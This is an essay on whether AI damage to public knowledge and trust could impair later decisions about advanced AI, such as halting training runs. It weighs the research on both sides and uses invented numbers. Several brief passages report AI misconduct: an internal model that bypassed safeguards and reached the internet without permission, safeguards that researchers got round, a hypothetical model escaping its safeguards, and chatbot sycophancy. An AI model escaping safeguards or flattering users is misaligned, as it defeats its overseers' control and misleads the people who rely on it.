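# Could damage to public knowledge and trust from today's AI impair later decisions about advanced AI?

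## The question and the chain of claims behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write text, produce pictures and video, choose much of what people see online and answer questions that people once took to a newspaper or an expert. Some researchers worry that these systems are damaging epistemics, meaning how well a person or a society finds out what is true and reasons from it to decisions. They worry most that governments and the public may soon face major decisions about far more capable AI while their knowledge and trust are damaged. Others answer that AI does little harm to public knowledge, or improves it, or that a few people will make the decisions regardless of what the public believes.

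One such decision is whether to halt the training of a more capable system when experts disagree about the danger. Two companies made similar decisions in 2026. In September OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. In November its rival Anthropic postponed training its next model until at least January, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Both companies acknowledged that they lose ground to competitors by waiting.

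Suppose the next company does not want to wait and the US government has the power to stop it. The government's advisers would disagree about whether it should. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called in November for a pause in training the most advanced systems. The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable but wants developers to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). David Sacks, a top adviser to President Trump on AI, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

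To choose well among these views, the government would need someone to have tested the system and reported the results honestly. The results would have to reach officials, members of Congress and voters largely intact, and those people would need a way to tell sound findings from marketing or unfounded alarm. Enough of them in both parties would have to accept the same basic facts for an order to survive the next election. All of this would have to happen before the training run ended.

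This question concerns epistemic security, a term that Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) use in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* for how well a society's ways of producing, sharing and judging information withstand interference and decay. They worked through hypothetical crises in a series of workshops, on the premise that a democracy needs reliable information to act together in a pandemic or on climate change.

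### The decisions in view

Halting a training run is one of several high-stakes AI decisions, a term for choices about advanced AI that are costly or impossible to reverse. Most of the others are already before legislators or under open discussion:

- What companies may release. A Senate draft of September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
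- When to shut down a system already running. A bipartisan House bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for a company that refused, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.
- Whether anyone should build some systems at all. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes a bill that would permanently ban AI of that kind, usually taken to mean AI far more capable than any human, and create a Cabinet department to police the industry.
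- What to agree with other states. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while it keeps its controls on exports.
- Who or what holds power afterwards. The research group Forethought, in *The good, the bad and the ugly*, expects societies to have to decide how to manage misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their makers did not intend), whether to grant AI systems rights and how to divide the resources of the cosmos.

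Not all government action on AI is high-stakes in this sense. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of one of them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month, Roll Call reports, and Anthropic restored the service. A mistake in imposing the controls would have been easy to correct, whereas a government that let a dangerous system go ahead might have no chance to correct its mistake.

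The largest of these decisions concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. "Pre-transformative" describes the period before then and the AI in use now. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their forecast relies on one estimate, that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. However, Todd found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that most forecasters over the previous 18 months had expected slower progress than occurred.

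### What AI might damage

Discussions of AI harming public knowledge tend to conflate trust in sources, agreement across political sides, and the time and attention people have to check claims. These can change independently, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

Surveys mainly measure institutional trust, which is confidence in bodies such as government, science and the press, and interpersonal trust, which is the belief that most other people can be trusted. AI could lower either by making convincing fakes common. It could also produce a liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake because everyone knows that convincing fakes exist. For example, if a genuine recording of engineers discussing a failed safety test leaks, and the company can plausibly call it AI-generated, the recording becomes much less persuasive. But a fall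 in trust can also be an improvement, as when the public stops believing an unreliable source. The useful measure is therefore whether people trust the right sources, which is much harder to survey than how much they trust.

People can fail to agree even when their trust in some sources stays high, because each side trusts its own sources. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other political side, as distinct from disagreement on issues. A voter with no fixed opinion on AI may still reject a test result because the opposing party cites it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that a polarised public elects representatives who will not compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws against pressing dangers.

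Information can take up too much of people's time and attention even when all of it is true. Information overload occurs when people or institutions receive more material than they have time to check and use. An agency that receives thousands of fluent, AI-written comments on a draft order must read them or risk missing the few that matter. The obvious remedy is to have AI read them. This is a form of cognitive offloading, which means handing thinking or checking to a tool. Offloading frees time when the tool is good, but Forethought fears that people who rely on such tools may lose the ability to think critically, and that their quality is hard to judge.

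### Four claims that must all hold

The worry that today's AI will impair later decisions rests on a chain of claims:

1. AI in use now lowers public epistemics.
2. Lower public epistemics make collective decisions worse.
3. This holds for decisions about advanced AI in particular.
4. The damage lasts until those decisions are taken.

If any one of the four is false, the worry fails, however strong the evidence for the other three.

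The argument fails at its first step if AI leaves the public as well informed as before, or better. Forethought thinks AI could make the public better or worse informed. Tools that trace claims to their origin or give anyone access to skilled forecasting might make the public harder to fool than ever before. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately leave out most such benefits. Their paper therefore supports the view that there are ways present AI could lead to serious harm, but it leaves open whether the harm outweighs the benefits.

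Even if AI does damage public knowledge, a government may still decide well if its officials, courts and scientific agencies work from their own evidence. Whether bad public knowledge leads to bad collective decisions depends on how much the public's beliefs constrain the people in charge.

Decisions about advanced AI may also depend less on public cooperation than the cases that make the argument intuitive. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen expect damaged information to matter particularly where the public's collective action directly affects how bad the outcome is, as in pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A vaccination campaign fails if enough people refuse the vaccine, whereas an order to stop a training run needs one company to obey. For unaligned AI, they describe a race between states or companies that cut corners on safety, and they don't mention a misinformed public. They do argue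 that polarisation obstructs legislation against existential dangers in general, which would include laws on AI. So they offer some support for the third claim, but it is less direct than their support for the claim about pandemics.

Finally, the damage has to be present when the decisions are made. It could fade before then, because people adapt to new kinds of deception and institutions find new ways to check. Forethought replies that people and institutions adapt at human speed while AI changes the conditions faster, and that inaccurate AI output can become training data for the next models. If the decisions come early, there will be little time to repair the damage, but also little time for slow kinds of damage, such as the loss of a skill through disuse, to build up.

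### A worked example with invented numbers

The table uses invented numbers to show how the claims combine. Each chance assumes that the claims above it hold. The last column gives the final result if the claim in that row were certain and the other chances stayed the same.

| Claim | Invented chance | Result if certain |
|---|---|---|
| AI in use now lowers public epistemics | 50% | 0.96 points |
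| Lower epistemics make collective decisions worse | 80% | 0.60 points |
| This holds for decisions about advanced AI | 40% | 1.20 points |
| The damage lasts until the decisions | 60% | 0.80 points |

The chance that the whole chain holds is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096, a little under one in ten. Suppose that, if the chain holds, the damage raises the chance of a wrong decision about the training run by 5 percentage points, from 30 to 35 per cent. The expected increase is then 0.096 × 5 = 0.48, or about half a percentage point.

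Each claim in the table has at least a 40 per cent chance of being true, but the chain as a whole is improbable, so a reader who finds every step plausible can easily overrate the conclusion. Estimating each chance in isolation and multiplying them can underrate it, because the claims may well support one another. Damage severe enough to spoil ordinary political decisions, for example, would probably also take a long time to repair.

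With these numbers, the expected increase is most sensitive to the claim about advanced AI in particular, because that claim is the least certain. If we were certain of it, the expected increase would rise from 0.48 to 1.20 points. If we were instead certain that lower epistemics harm decisions in general, it would rise only to 0.60. A researcher who could run only one study would therefore learn more by studying how governments make decisions about AI than by studying whether ignorance harms political decisions in general.

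The size of the effect matters even more. If reasonable people could estimate it at anywhere from half a point to 20 points, the result ranges from about 0.05 to 1.9 points. No single link could change the result fortyfold unless it failed outright. A single average also hides any threshold beyond which society can no longer cope.

The calculation so far also counts only harm. Suppose that, alongside the 50 per cent chance of harm, there is a 30 per cent chance that AI improves public epistemics and a 20 per cent chance that it makes no difference. Suppose too that an improvement would help decisions as much as damage would hurt them. The net figure is then (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 5, or about 0.19 points. This is less than half the earlier figure, although harm is still the most likely outcome.

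### Small effects, large stakes and Ord's risk factors

Half a percentage point may matter here, though it would be negligible in most political questions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat a standard argument that when the possible loss is large enough, even a slight reduction in its probability has a very high expected value. If one in ten wrong decisions about the training run ended in human extinction (another invented figure), an increase of 0.48 points in the chance of a wrong decision would add roughly one chance in 2,100 of extinction. With some eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 3.8 million lives, not counting future generations.

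People insure their houses against risks of about one in 2,100, so a chance of that size is not too remote to consider. Many people reasonably distrust calculations like this because a large enough stake can make almost any remote possibility look urgent. A better objection here is that many other things also slightly change the chance of a wrong decision, such as the quality of a president's advisers or the strength of a lobby, and the same calculation would make each of them look important. The calculation shows that damage to public knowledge could deserve attention, but we would have to compare it with those other things to know whether it deserves more than they do.

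The philosopher Toby Ord's concept of an existential risk factor suits such comparisons. *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction as well as permanent collapse or tyranny. An existential risk factor is a condition that makes such a catastrophe more likely or harder to respond to, without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers. Humanity might be able to recover from the war itself, but the war could push the states involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to fund the invention of worse ones.

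Ord took the idea from public health, where researchers ask how much less disease there would be overall if nobody smoked. We can similarly ask how much less existential risk there would be without the prospect of great-power war. Ord puts the total existential risk for this century at about one in six, and guesses that removing that prospect might eliminate as much as a tenth of it, which is more than one percentage point.

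Damage to public knowledge and trust would count as a risk factor under both parts of Ord's definition. It could make a catastrophe more likely, for example if a government allowed a dangerous system because it disbelieved an accurate warning. It could also weaken the response, for example if a country could not agree to shut a system down once the danger was clear. With the invented numbers, the damage adds about 0.05 percentage points of risk for a single decision, less than a twentieth of Ord's guess for war. The added risk would be larger if the same damage affected several decisions in turn, and zero if any of the four claims were false.

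## The case that the damage will impair later decisions

Supporters of this view developed it for emergencies in general before they applied it to AI. The 2020 report by Seger and colleagues grew out of workshops that the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) ran with a British defence laboratory. According to CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, participants worked through six invented crises, including a pandemic, an economic collapse, a campaign of ethnic cleansing and "epistemic babble", in which most people can no longer tell truth from fiction. For each crisis, they mapped who was making it worse, who was trying to contain it and how both groups influenced the public, then looked for places to intervene.

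Similar weaknesses appeared in crisis after crisis. Hostile groups and people who spread falsehoods by mistake can both interfere with public decisions more easily than in the past. Citizens of rich countries have access to more information than anyone before them but no more time to read it, so an essential message may not reach everyone who needs it. Publishers compete for their attention and sometimes give up accuracy to win it.

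Insular communities form quickly online, and they last because their members reject information that challenges the group's beliefs. Publishing accurate information does little for them if they already distrust the publisher. It has also become harder to judge which sources are reliable. Two years before ChatGPT's release, CSER blamed this partly on software that generates text and on the algorithms that choose what people see on social media.

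Seger and colleagues warn against fixing these weaknesses one at a time, because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, they propose helping people identify trustworthy sources, and CSER suggests certifying news organisations that take proper care over facts. But a community that distrusts the certifying body might treat its certificate as a reason to avoid the source.

CSER argues that damage to public knowledge and trust could impair decisions because people are less likely to act together if they disagree about the nature of a crisis or whether a proposed response would work. Disagreement about the response alone can prevent action. Members of Congress might all accept that an AI system is dangerous and still not halt its training, because half of them believe a halt would only give China the lead.

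### From social media to existential risk

In 2022, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen connected this concern to existential risk. They proposed that AI already in use could raise the risk from other sources, such as nuclear weapons and pandemics, whereas much of the earlier writing on existential risk from AI assumed systems at least as capable as humans. They drew a diagram of the causal links between the present effects of AI and the sources of existential risk.

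One of these paths starts with advertising, which pays for most of the internet. Companies earn more when users stay longer, so they train their systems to select posts and search results that hold attention. Angry and emotional material holds attention well, so the systems show more of it, and users become more polarised and less well informed. Polarised users then spread more misinformation, and governments that run disinformation campaigns exploit the divisions and deepen them. The path ends in deadlocked legislatures and a loss of trust in democratic institutions.

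This path requires no AI more capable than that of 2022, so the argument doesn't depend on speculation about future machines. But a line on a diagram shows only that an effect is possible, not that it is large. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their paths as a hypothesis and leave aside AI's benefits.

Public beliefs could also help start the race that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think could lead to unaligned AI. They argue that even if China's rise is not a danger, the widespread view that it is could contribute to an AI arms race, which would discourage safety precautions and international agreements. If so, false reports of a rival's progress could speed up the race. They do not make this last point, but it links damaged public knowledge to dangerous AI more directly than their argument about polarised legislatures does.

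### A rising threshold

One objection is that public knowledge is not getting worse. Elizabeth Seger, the 2020 report's lead author, concedes much of this. In her December 2022 article *Exploring epistemic security*, she wrote that the world is in one respect "more epistemically secure than ever before", because technology makes it easier than ever to discover and spread useful information.

Seger separates three features of epistemic security. SERI's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk* lists them as the accessibility of information, the safety of the information environment and the sensitivity of the people who receive it. An environment is unsafe when falsehoods circulate among truths, and people are sensitive when they can tell the two apart. Seger thinks access is excellent but people struggle to tell true from false. When they are short of time, they rely on shortcuts such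 as believing what many others seem to believe, and anyone with enough automated accounts can make a belief look popular.

The following year she made an argument that requires no decline at all. Epistemic security should be a priority among global catastrophic risks (GCRs), according to Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, but not because "our current state of epistemic security is particularly dire" or because the threats to it will get much worse. Her reason is that societies need more of it than they used to. The argument has five steps:

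1. To prepare for a danger or respond to it, a society needs at least a certain level of epistemic security. This is the threshold.
2. Harder dangers have higher thresholds.
3. The dangers that societies face are becoming harder.
4. The threshold is therefore rising.
5. If a society's epistemic security rises more slowly than the threshold, it will eventually be too low, even if it never falls.

Advanced AI may well be a danger with a high threshold. In a pandemic, people can see that others are ill, but a government that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe has to act before any harm is visible, based on technical tests that few people can check. Seger argues that in crises generally, an unreliable information environment makes emerging threats harder to notice, and that an adversary could use disinformation to distract officials from them.

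An example with invented numbers shows how a gap can open between a society's epistemic security and the level it needs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the society starts at 60 and gains 1 point a year, while the level it needs starts at 50 and rises by 4 points a year. The last column of the table shows the same society if AI does enough damage to turn the yearly gain into a yearly loss of 1 point.

| Year | Level needed | Level without AI damage | Level with AI damage |
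|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 54 | 61 | 59 |
| 2 | 58 | 62 | 58 |
| 3 | 62 | 63 | 57 |
| 4 | 66 | 64 | 56 |
| 5 | 70 | 65 | 55 |

Without any damage, the society falls below the level it needs after three years and four months, even though its public knowledge improves every year. With the damage, it falls below that level after two years, and the shortfall in year 5 is 15 points instead of 5. So the damage matters, but preventing all of it would delay the shortfall by only 16 months.

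Seger's conclusion that epistemic security deserves priority could therefore be right even if today's AI does no harm. But in that case, today's AI would not have impaired the later decisions. The claim that it does impair them also requires evidence that AI lowers epistemic security, or at least slows its rise.

Her argument does support the worry in another way, by explaining how damage could matter before anyone detects its effects. Suppose the society in the table loses 2 points once, at the start, and then improves as before. It still copes for more than two and a half years because it has points to spare, but it then falls below the threshold eight months earlier than it would have without the loss. A researcher who studied how well it handled crises in year 1 would correctly find no effect in that year.

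Several findings would count against the argument. The threshold might not be rising, since technology can also reduce the need for public agreement. For instance, reliable monitoring of data centres might let two countries enforce an AI treaty without trusting each other's statements. Epistemic security might also be rising as fast as the threshold, perhaps because AI makes claims easier to check. Or there might be no threshold, because societies' handling of crises worsens gradually as their knowledge declines, or because it depends little on public knowledge.

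Researchers could test this by measuring epistemic security in many countries before a crisis and then comparing how the countries fared. If they measured it only afterward, they could explain any failure by saying that the country must have been below the threshold, and no evidence could count against the theory.

### Many small harms

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is also interested in thresholds, but she thinks enough small harms could add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In the familiar "decisive" hypothesis, a superintelligent system or something similar causes an abrupt disaster. In the "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

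The smaller disruptions include manipulation, false content, cyber attacks, mass surveillance, discrimination and job losses. Society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken markets, democratic institutions and social trust. These depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest. Once they are fragile enough, a modest shock could trigger a collapse.

This differs from Ord's view, which Kasirzadeh quotes as an example of the decisive hypothesis. Ord regards an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, so damage to public knowledge could at most make such an event more likely. For Kasirzadeh, the same damage could be one of many harms that together cause the catastrophe.

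If she is right, studies of one harm at a time could be misleading. One team might find that fake videos have little effect and another might find the same for chatbots, and both could be correct even if the total effect was large. But small harms add up only if society is slow to repair them. Suppose AI does 2 points of new damage every year, on the same invented scale. If society repairs a fifth of the existing damage each year, the total will never exceed 10 points. If it repairs only a twentieth, the total will climb towards 40. Kasirzadeh's paper therefore gives us a reason to measure the total damage and the rate of repair. It does not give us a reason to expect collapse, because she does not try to establish how much damage would be critical.

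Other researchers have taken up her distinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, list "epistemic erosion" first among accumulative risks. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) extends the concern from the public to institutions. AI changes how much effort it takes to participate in public life, for example by writing people's submissions for them, which may leave institutions with a less accurate picture of what the public wants.

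### Rehearsing a crisis

Seger returned to invented crises in a project by Demos, a British think tank, and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The project used red-teaming, in which participants plan as an attacker would in order to find weaknesses, as Seger (2026), in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, explains. In September 2025 the organisers gathered 30 experts from industry, academia and government, who developed four scenarios for the United Kingdom:

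- Rumours and deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or videos of real people) cause a run on the banks.
- After a far-right chemical attack, a disinformation campaign blames a minority community, and retaliatory violence follows.
- Corrupted digital records and unverifiable evidence stop the courts from holding people to account.
- A foreign technological superpower uses its control over digital infrastructure to cripple essential services.

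*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the bank run in most detail. Hostile states first exaggerate the real weaknesses of British banks for some time. When small but genuine thefts from customers' accounts come to light, the attackers present them as proof of a cover-up, and customers stop believing official reassurances. Panic spreads through social media and messaging apps, helped by deepfakes of trusted financial figures. So many people try to move their money that the banks' systems fail. One bank then needs emergency support from the Treasury, which the public takes as confirmation that the banks are collapsing.

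The decisive moment comes when customers stop believing the authorities. After that, real events worsen the panic, and so do sensible attempts to end it, such as the Treasury's support.

Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose that, after months of partly true stories about AI companies hiding their failures, a company reports that one of its models briefly escaped its safeguards. A regulator investigates and correctly concludes that the model is safe to use, but much of the public sees this as another cover-up. People could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If they have heard for years that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound impressive, they may dismiss an accurate warning as marketing. But while frightened customers can bring down a bank by withdrawing their money, a frightened public can stop a training run only by persuading a government or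 a company to stop it.

Seger supports the scenarios with real precedents. In 2019, false rumours about Metro Bank spread on WhatsApp and led customers to withdraw money, although the bank was solvent. The rumours seemed credible because the bank's share price had fallen. In 2024, officials were slow to release information after an attack in Southport, so people made up stories about the attacker's identity. Riots followed, with violence against Muslims and migrants.

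These cases are good evidence that falsehoods can make a crisis worse, particularly when officials say too little or people already distrust them. They are weaker evidence about AI, because ordinary rumours could have done the same damage and Seger does not attribute either case to AI. Her clearest example of harm from AI is much smaller. Scammers used fake videos of Martin Lewis, a well-known British consumer adviser, to persuade one person to put £76,000 into a nonexistent fund.

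Scenario exercises help find weak points, especially when several organisations each understand only part of a system. They can also show which remedies would help in more than one crisis. The experts found seven areas for action that mattered in all four scenarios, including local news, digital signatures that prove where a recording came from, and agreed emergency procedures for social media companies.

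But we cannot use these exercises to estimate how likely a crisis is. The organisers set out to study crises in which information fails, so we should expect information failures to do great harm in them. Detail can also mislead, because each extra step makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Seger says the bank run has not happened because "the right combination of factors has not yet aligned", which may be true, but one could say the same of any disaster that never happens.

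The best evidence for the method would be a record of successful predictions. Seger says that similar exercises anticipated the communication failures of the COVID-19 pandemic and events like the Southport riots. According to the newsletter Distillations/Constellations (*dinner parties and information ecosystems*, 2026), one scenario from 2018 involved a global pandemic with speculation about its origin, widespread disinformation and extra pressure on health services. That closely matches what happened, but the 2020 report also covered ethnic cleansing and a general inability to tell truth from fiction, neither of which has happened in Britain. To judge the method fairly, we would have to count those scenarios too, and ask how many people who didn't use the method also expected a pandemic.

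Crest Advisory (2026) supported a report for Britain's National Preparedness Commission that modelled three other crises, drawing on published evidence, 12 interviews and two expert roundtables. It also concluded that people acting in bad faith exploit falling trust and make crises worse. This agreement between exercises does not settle the matter, because it adds little if both groups of experts began with the same assumptions.

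### Using AI to judge AI

The most direct argument about AI policy comes from Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*. The paper has 30 authors, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Seger and Kasirzadeh are also authors, so it develops their earlier arguments and does not independently confirm them. It identifies three main ways in which AI could damage public knowledge:

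- Persuasion and manipulation. People can use AI to manipulate voters or customers, radicalise others or escalate a conflict. AI can also do harm that nobody intends, for example through sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.
- Cognitive offloading. The authors think that people can hand over their thinking to AI in a way that earlier tools did not allow, and that their own abilities may decline as a result.
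- Feedback loops. People learn from AI, AI systems learn from people and from one another, and the range of ideas in circulation narrows. The authors say that this is already making ideas more uniform, and that it might later divide people into separate groups.

They expect these problems to reinforce one another. For example, a congressional aide who no longer checks a chatbot's summaries is less likely to notice when one is slanted. If other offices use the same chatbot, they may repeat the same mistake, and the documents they publish may become training data for the next model.

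Yang and colleagues warn of a risk rather than predict harm. They think AI could improve public knowledge more than any earlier technology, but say "this will not happen by default". They want institutions to prepare because the harm is possible and could be serious, just as a city might build flood defences without expecting a flood in any particular year. Pointing out that the harm has not happened yet is therefore not enough to refute their argument. The paper also does not prove that AI will leave the public worse informed overall.

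Seger and colleagues worried about polarisation, which prevents people from agreeing. The narrowing of ideas would harm decisions in a different way, because people who all rely on the same AI system might easily agree on something wrong.

Relying on the same AI system can make a group's judgment less accurate even when it makes each member's more accurate. Suppose five advisers must judge whether a new model is safe, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time, because correct advisers can outvote mistaken ones. If all five instead adopt the answer of an AI system that is right 80 per cent of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 80 per cent. Real advisers already share many sources, so they would have less independence to lose. And if the AI system were right 90 per cent of the time, the group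 would do better by relying on it.

The danger is greatest when the decision is about AI itself. Officials who doubt a drug company's claims can ask scientists who have no connection with the company, but when they doubt an AI company's claims, their scientists, their staff and the journalists they read may all use that company's models, or models trained on similar data. A flaw that made a new model dangerous might also make the older models these people use less likely to detect it. Yang and colleagues conclude that humanity's ability to deal with the risks of AI and other risks may depend on how well its institutions can withstand this kind of damage, and that it may be critical to act before that ability declines.

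## The case that AI does little harm to public knowledge, or improves it

Two groups of critics reject the first claim in the chain, that today's AI damages public knowledge. One group, mostly researchers who study political communication, argues that AI has little effect on what the public believes because very little that people read or watch changes their minds. The other, led by the philosopher Dan Williams, argues that chatbots improve public knowledge because their answers are closer to expert opinion than what people find on social media.

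These views have different consequences for later decisions. In the invented training-run example, where harm was more likely than improvement, AI raised the chance of a wrong decision by about 0.19 percentage points. If the effect were a tenth as large in both directions, the increase would be 0.02 points. If the chances of harm and improvement were swapped, today's AI would reduce the chance of a wrong decision by 0.19 points.

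### Why AI may change few minds

After ChatGPT's release, many commentators expected AI-made falsehoods to disrupt the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence afterwards and concluded that these commentators had overestimated AI's influence.

The fear assumes that AI helps people who spread falsehoods more than it helps honest publishers, that the falsehoods reach voters, and that they change what voters think or do. Simon and Altay accept the first assumption for the sake of argument but doubt the other two.

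Voters are hard to persuade. American campaigns spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 election cycle, yet the best studies find that political advertising has very small effects. In 2017, Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no average effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. Aggarwal and colleagues later showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 adverts each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. If hundreds of professional adverts barely affect a voter, one fake video probably won't do much more.

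There is only weak early evidence that AI can make messages more persuasive by tailoring them to each reader. Hackenburg and Margetts found that tailored messages written by GPT-4, a 2023 model, were persuasive but not measurably more so than its generic ones.

A falsehood also has to compete for attention. During an election, voters already receive more messages than they can read, and most of them get their news from a few sources they trust. A fake from an unknown account will rarely reach them, however realistic it is. Simon and Altay expect a low-quality phone video shared by the BBC to have far more influence than a polished one from an ordinary user, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it.

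The people who do consume a lot of misinformation mostly seek it out. For example, people who dislike vaccines are much more likely to visit websites that criticise vaccines. These readers can already find more false material than they have time to read, so Simon and Altay see no reason why a larger supply would make them read more.

Pfänder and Altay combined studies from 40 countries with more than 194,000 participants, and found that people were good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. That scepticism helps protect elections from invented scandals. But if a safety test finds a real danger in a new AI model, the public's main mistake might be to disbelieve the result.

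### What researchers found in 2024

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Simon and Altay also collected several estimates of how much of the material in circulation came from AI:

| Place | Material examined | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
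| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Claims examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Worldwide | Misinformation that fact-checkers found on Meta's platforms | under 1% |

These figures probably miss some AI material, because a fact-checker can often recognise a fake video but may not be able to tell whether AI wrote a paragraph. They also measure how common the material was, not how much it influenced people. Simon and Altay say better data are needed, and they think the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on elections but not subtle ones. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis is about subtle effects, so the 2024 elections are much weaker evidence against it than against predictions of sudden disruption.

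In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined each of the 78 examples in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They judged whether each example was intended to deceive and, for those that were, estimated the cost of making similar content without AI.

They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. Most of the campaign material among these 39 was openly meant to improve a candidate's publicity. For instance, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis spoke to voters with an AI copy of it and told them he was doing so. In Venezuela, journalists used AI-generated presenters to avoid government retaliation.

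The other 39 were deceptive, but each could have been imitated for a few hundred dollars or less with a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor. Many successful fakes were even simpler. Someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk or unwell, and someone else cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. In the News Literacy Project's American data, such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-made content.

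Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that the main difficulty in misleading the public is getting people to see a falsehood. AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but not to distribute. Most people who see and believe one already agreed with its message, and it doesn't take a sophisticated fake to convince them.

### Replies to the small-effects view

The database contains only deepfakes that somebody noticed and reported, as does a similar German Marshall Fund list of 133 entries that Kapoor and Narayanan mention. They acknowledge that the database may have many gaps. But for AI fakes to have been as common as cheap fakes in the American data, fact-checkers would have had to miss six out of every seven AI fakes while catching every cheap fake.

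The distinction between deceptive and non-deceptive uses is also less useful for judging effects on public knowledge than for judging motives. Kapoor and Narayanan count a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question as non-deceptive because nobody meant to mislead, but the person who asked is still misinformed.

At Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of $300 each, ten fakes made without AI cost $3,000, which any campaign can afford, but 10,000 different ones cost $3 million. AI could therefore let groups run large operations that they could never have paid for otherwise. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the extra fakes would compete for the same people's attention, so 10,000 would not do a thousand times the damage of ten.

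That answer depends on distribution remaining difficult. According to *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Columbia SIPA Institute of Global Politics, 2026), opportunities to distribute synthetic content have expanded, and much of this content is designed to attract attention or rank highly in search results. "Slop" commonly means low-quality material mass-produced with AI. If recommendation systems select whatever holds attention, someone can publish thousands of versions and let the platform find the few that work. The institute proposes research into how much this matters and does not assume the effects are bad.

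A more serious limitation is that the AI systems available during the 2024 elections were weaker than those now in use, and campaigns barely used them for persuasion. Simon and Altay cite a review by the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs, which found that most campaign teams used AI for tasks such as drafting emails and organising events. The 2024 elections therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if many people tried to persuade voters with AI.

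Newer experiments have found larger effects. In one British trial, opposition voters who talked to the most persuasive model shifted by 25 percentage points, AIhub reports. But *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research of this kind measures what happens when people have to see the message, and outside an experiment voters can close the window. Better models would therefore weaken the argument that people are hard to persuade more than the argument that their attention is hard to get.

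Some political scientists still expect even the newer AI systems to have small effects. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) predict that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve at scale. They think AI will mostly reinforce existing habits.

They make two exceptions. AI makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce content and monitor others, and governments that control AI development may build their preferred version of events into the models. The second exception matters because it doesn't require anyone to distribute propaganda. A citizen who asks a state-controlled chatbot about a protest might receive the government's account without seeing a fake video.

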